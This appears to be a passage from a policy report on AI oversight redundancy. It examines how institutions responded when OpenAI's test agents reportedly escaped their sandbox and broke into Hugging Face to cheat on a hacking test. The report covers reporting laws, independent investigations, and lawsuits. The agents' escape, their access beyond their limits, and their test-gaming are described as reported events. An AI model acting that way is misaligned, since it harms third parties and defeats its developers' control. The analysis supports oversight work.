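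Auditors could use small drills to estimate how often warnings go unanswered, by sending a dummy warning to the incident inbox every week at an unpredictable hour. If somebody answers all 52 in a year within a day of each being sent, the true failure rate is probably below 6%. Software companies go further. Netflix, for example, wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that switches off the company's servers at random, so engineers have to build services that survive the loss.

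The follow-up to an exercise needs as much planning as the exercise itself. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) divides incident handling into preparation, rapid response and a final phase in which companies strengthen their defences. Crimson Contagion had no effective version of that last phase. After an AI exercise, every fault should be assigned to a named official, with a date and a cost for fixing it, and the auditors should repeat the failed parts within a year. Faults that need a new law should go straight to the legislature, since no agency can fix them. If the results are published, a hostile minister could use a bad one as an excuse to abolish the Cyber Agency, but keeping them secret would make it too easy for everybody to do nothing.

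### How institutions responded to the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to cheat on a hacking test. Several oversight bodies eventually became involved, and their response shows what American oversight could do without rehearsal.

No government institution is known to have detected the attack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face noticed and stopped it without help. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Hugging Face made the breach public on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

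Officials had not finished deciding how to handle such an event. In May, Raunak and Cihon (2026), of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its AI testing center, were still comparing definitions of an AI incident in their slides.

It is also doubtful that OpenAI had to report the break-in. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the definition of a "critical safety incident" that California shares with New York and Illinois. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to evade control, but only if this happens outside a test meant to provoke that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

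Arnold and Llerena conclude that the break-in arguably fell outside all four. They object that a report is supposed to start an investigation, but nobody can tell whether a model deceived its developer until somebody has investigated. This criticism is convincing, and it applies to all three state laws because they share the same wording.

OpenAI invited two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. They worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days and took no payment. METR (2026) published their report on 26 August, but the investigation covered only how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explains that the agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, the extent of the security breach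 and its plans for repairing the damage.

OpenAI published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day. The report says the security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings. METR's agreement did not include an independent check on the safeguards, and CrowdStrike's involvement does not provide one because the company was advising OpenAI.

The governments were slower but had legal powers. California announced a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November the state sued, accusing OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and creating a public nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking binding court orders, the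 surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation of its Unfair Competition Law.

These laws are older and more general than California's new AI law, and they are a good example of functional redundancy. The legislature did not write them for AI, so the narrow definition of an AI incident did not limit them.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also relied on consumer protection law. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents about security incidents and safeguards, according to Axios. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reports that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI's announcement, so it was not purely a response to the break-in.

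The table counts days from that announcement, because until then nobody outside the companies knew whom to investigate.

| Function | Who performed it | Time taken | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the attack | Hugging Face, the victim | Before the announcement | No overseer |
| Telling the public | Both companies, voluntarily | Hugging Face five days earlier | No clear legal duty |
| Examining the agents' behaviour | METR and Redwood | 36 days | Once, with OpenAI's consent |
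| Demanding documents | California and the FTC | 71 and 85 days | Twice |
| Checking the repaired safeguards | OpenAI and its advisers | 36 days | Nobody independent, as far as is publicly known |
| Ordering OpenAI to change its testing | Nobody; California has asked a court to do so | 118 days to ask | Nobody yet |
| Seeking penalties | California; the FTC may follow | 118 days | Once, perhaps twice |

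Overseers overlapped only in the later work of demanding documents and preparing penalties. No public overseer covered the functions that could have limited the damage in the first days. The time limits proposed for the imaginary country allowed up to a year for fines, so California's lawsuit was early by that standard. The limits also called for a short halt to be possible within a day, but nobody is known to have ordered one in four months.

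METR got detailed evidence about one incident through consent-based access, and California used its legal powers to find out how many others there were. METR received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their reasoning. California complains that its subpoenas produced little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. But OpenAI acknowledged to the state's investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

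These are a prosecutor's allegations, which no court has yet tested. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published. That is a fair defence of OpenAI's openness about this break-in, but it does not explain the incidents the company had kept private.

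Other bodies tried to fill the gaps. On 30 July a coalition of AI policy and safety groups asked the administration for an independent investigation, according to MeriTalk. Fifteen states joined in demanding answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In early October, responding to a separate episode involving Anthropic, a White House task force told the whole industry to report incidents immediately. As of September, Axios reported, Congress had passed no law on what counts as an incident or who should investigate one. The new federal duty is therefore as easy for a later president to remove as Biden's was.

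The break-in tested resilience only partly. It put a heavy load on the oversight system, but no overseer closed, so none had to take over another's work. The gaps were in functions that nobody had ever been assigned. A country that had also lost METR's investigators or California's lawyers would have learned much less about the break-in.

### Signs of redundancy that exists only on paper

An outsider can often recognise a backup that would not work without staging an exercise or waiting for a disaster. These are the signs to look for:

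- The backup has never done the job while the first body was absent. Most of the EU's new AI authorities were in this position when Rost rated them.
- Its legal power comes from a bill that has not passed, or from an agreement that a company can cancel.
- Several laws or agencies use the same narrow definition, so an incident that escapes one escapes them all.
- The trigger takes as long as the function is allowed to be missing.
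- Several bodies can punish a company afterwards, but none can make it stop today.
- Overseers learned about the last serious incident from the company that caused it or from the victim.
- Every exercise begins with a warning to the participants, and nobody has ever failed one.
- The same fault appears in one exercise report after another, with no official responsible for fixing it.
- The country's score rose when the government published its plan, before the backup had hired anybody.
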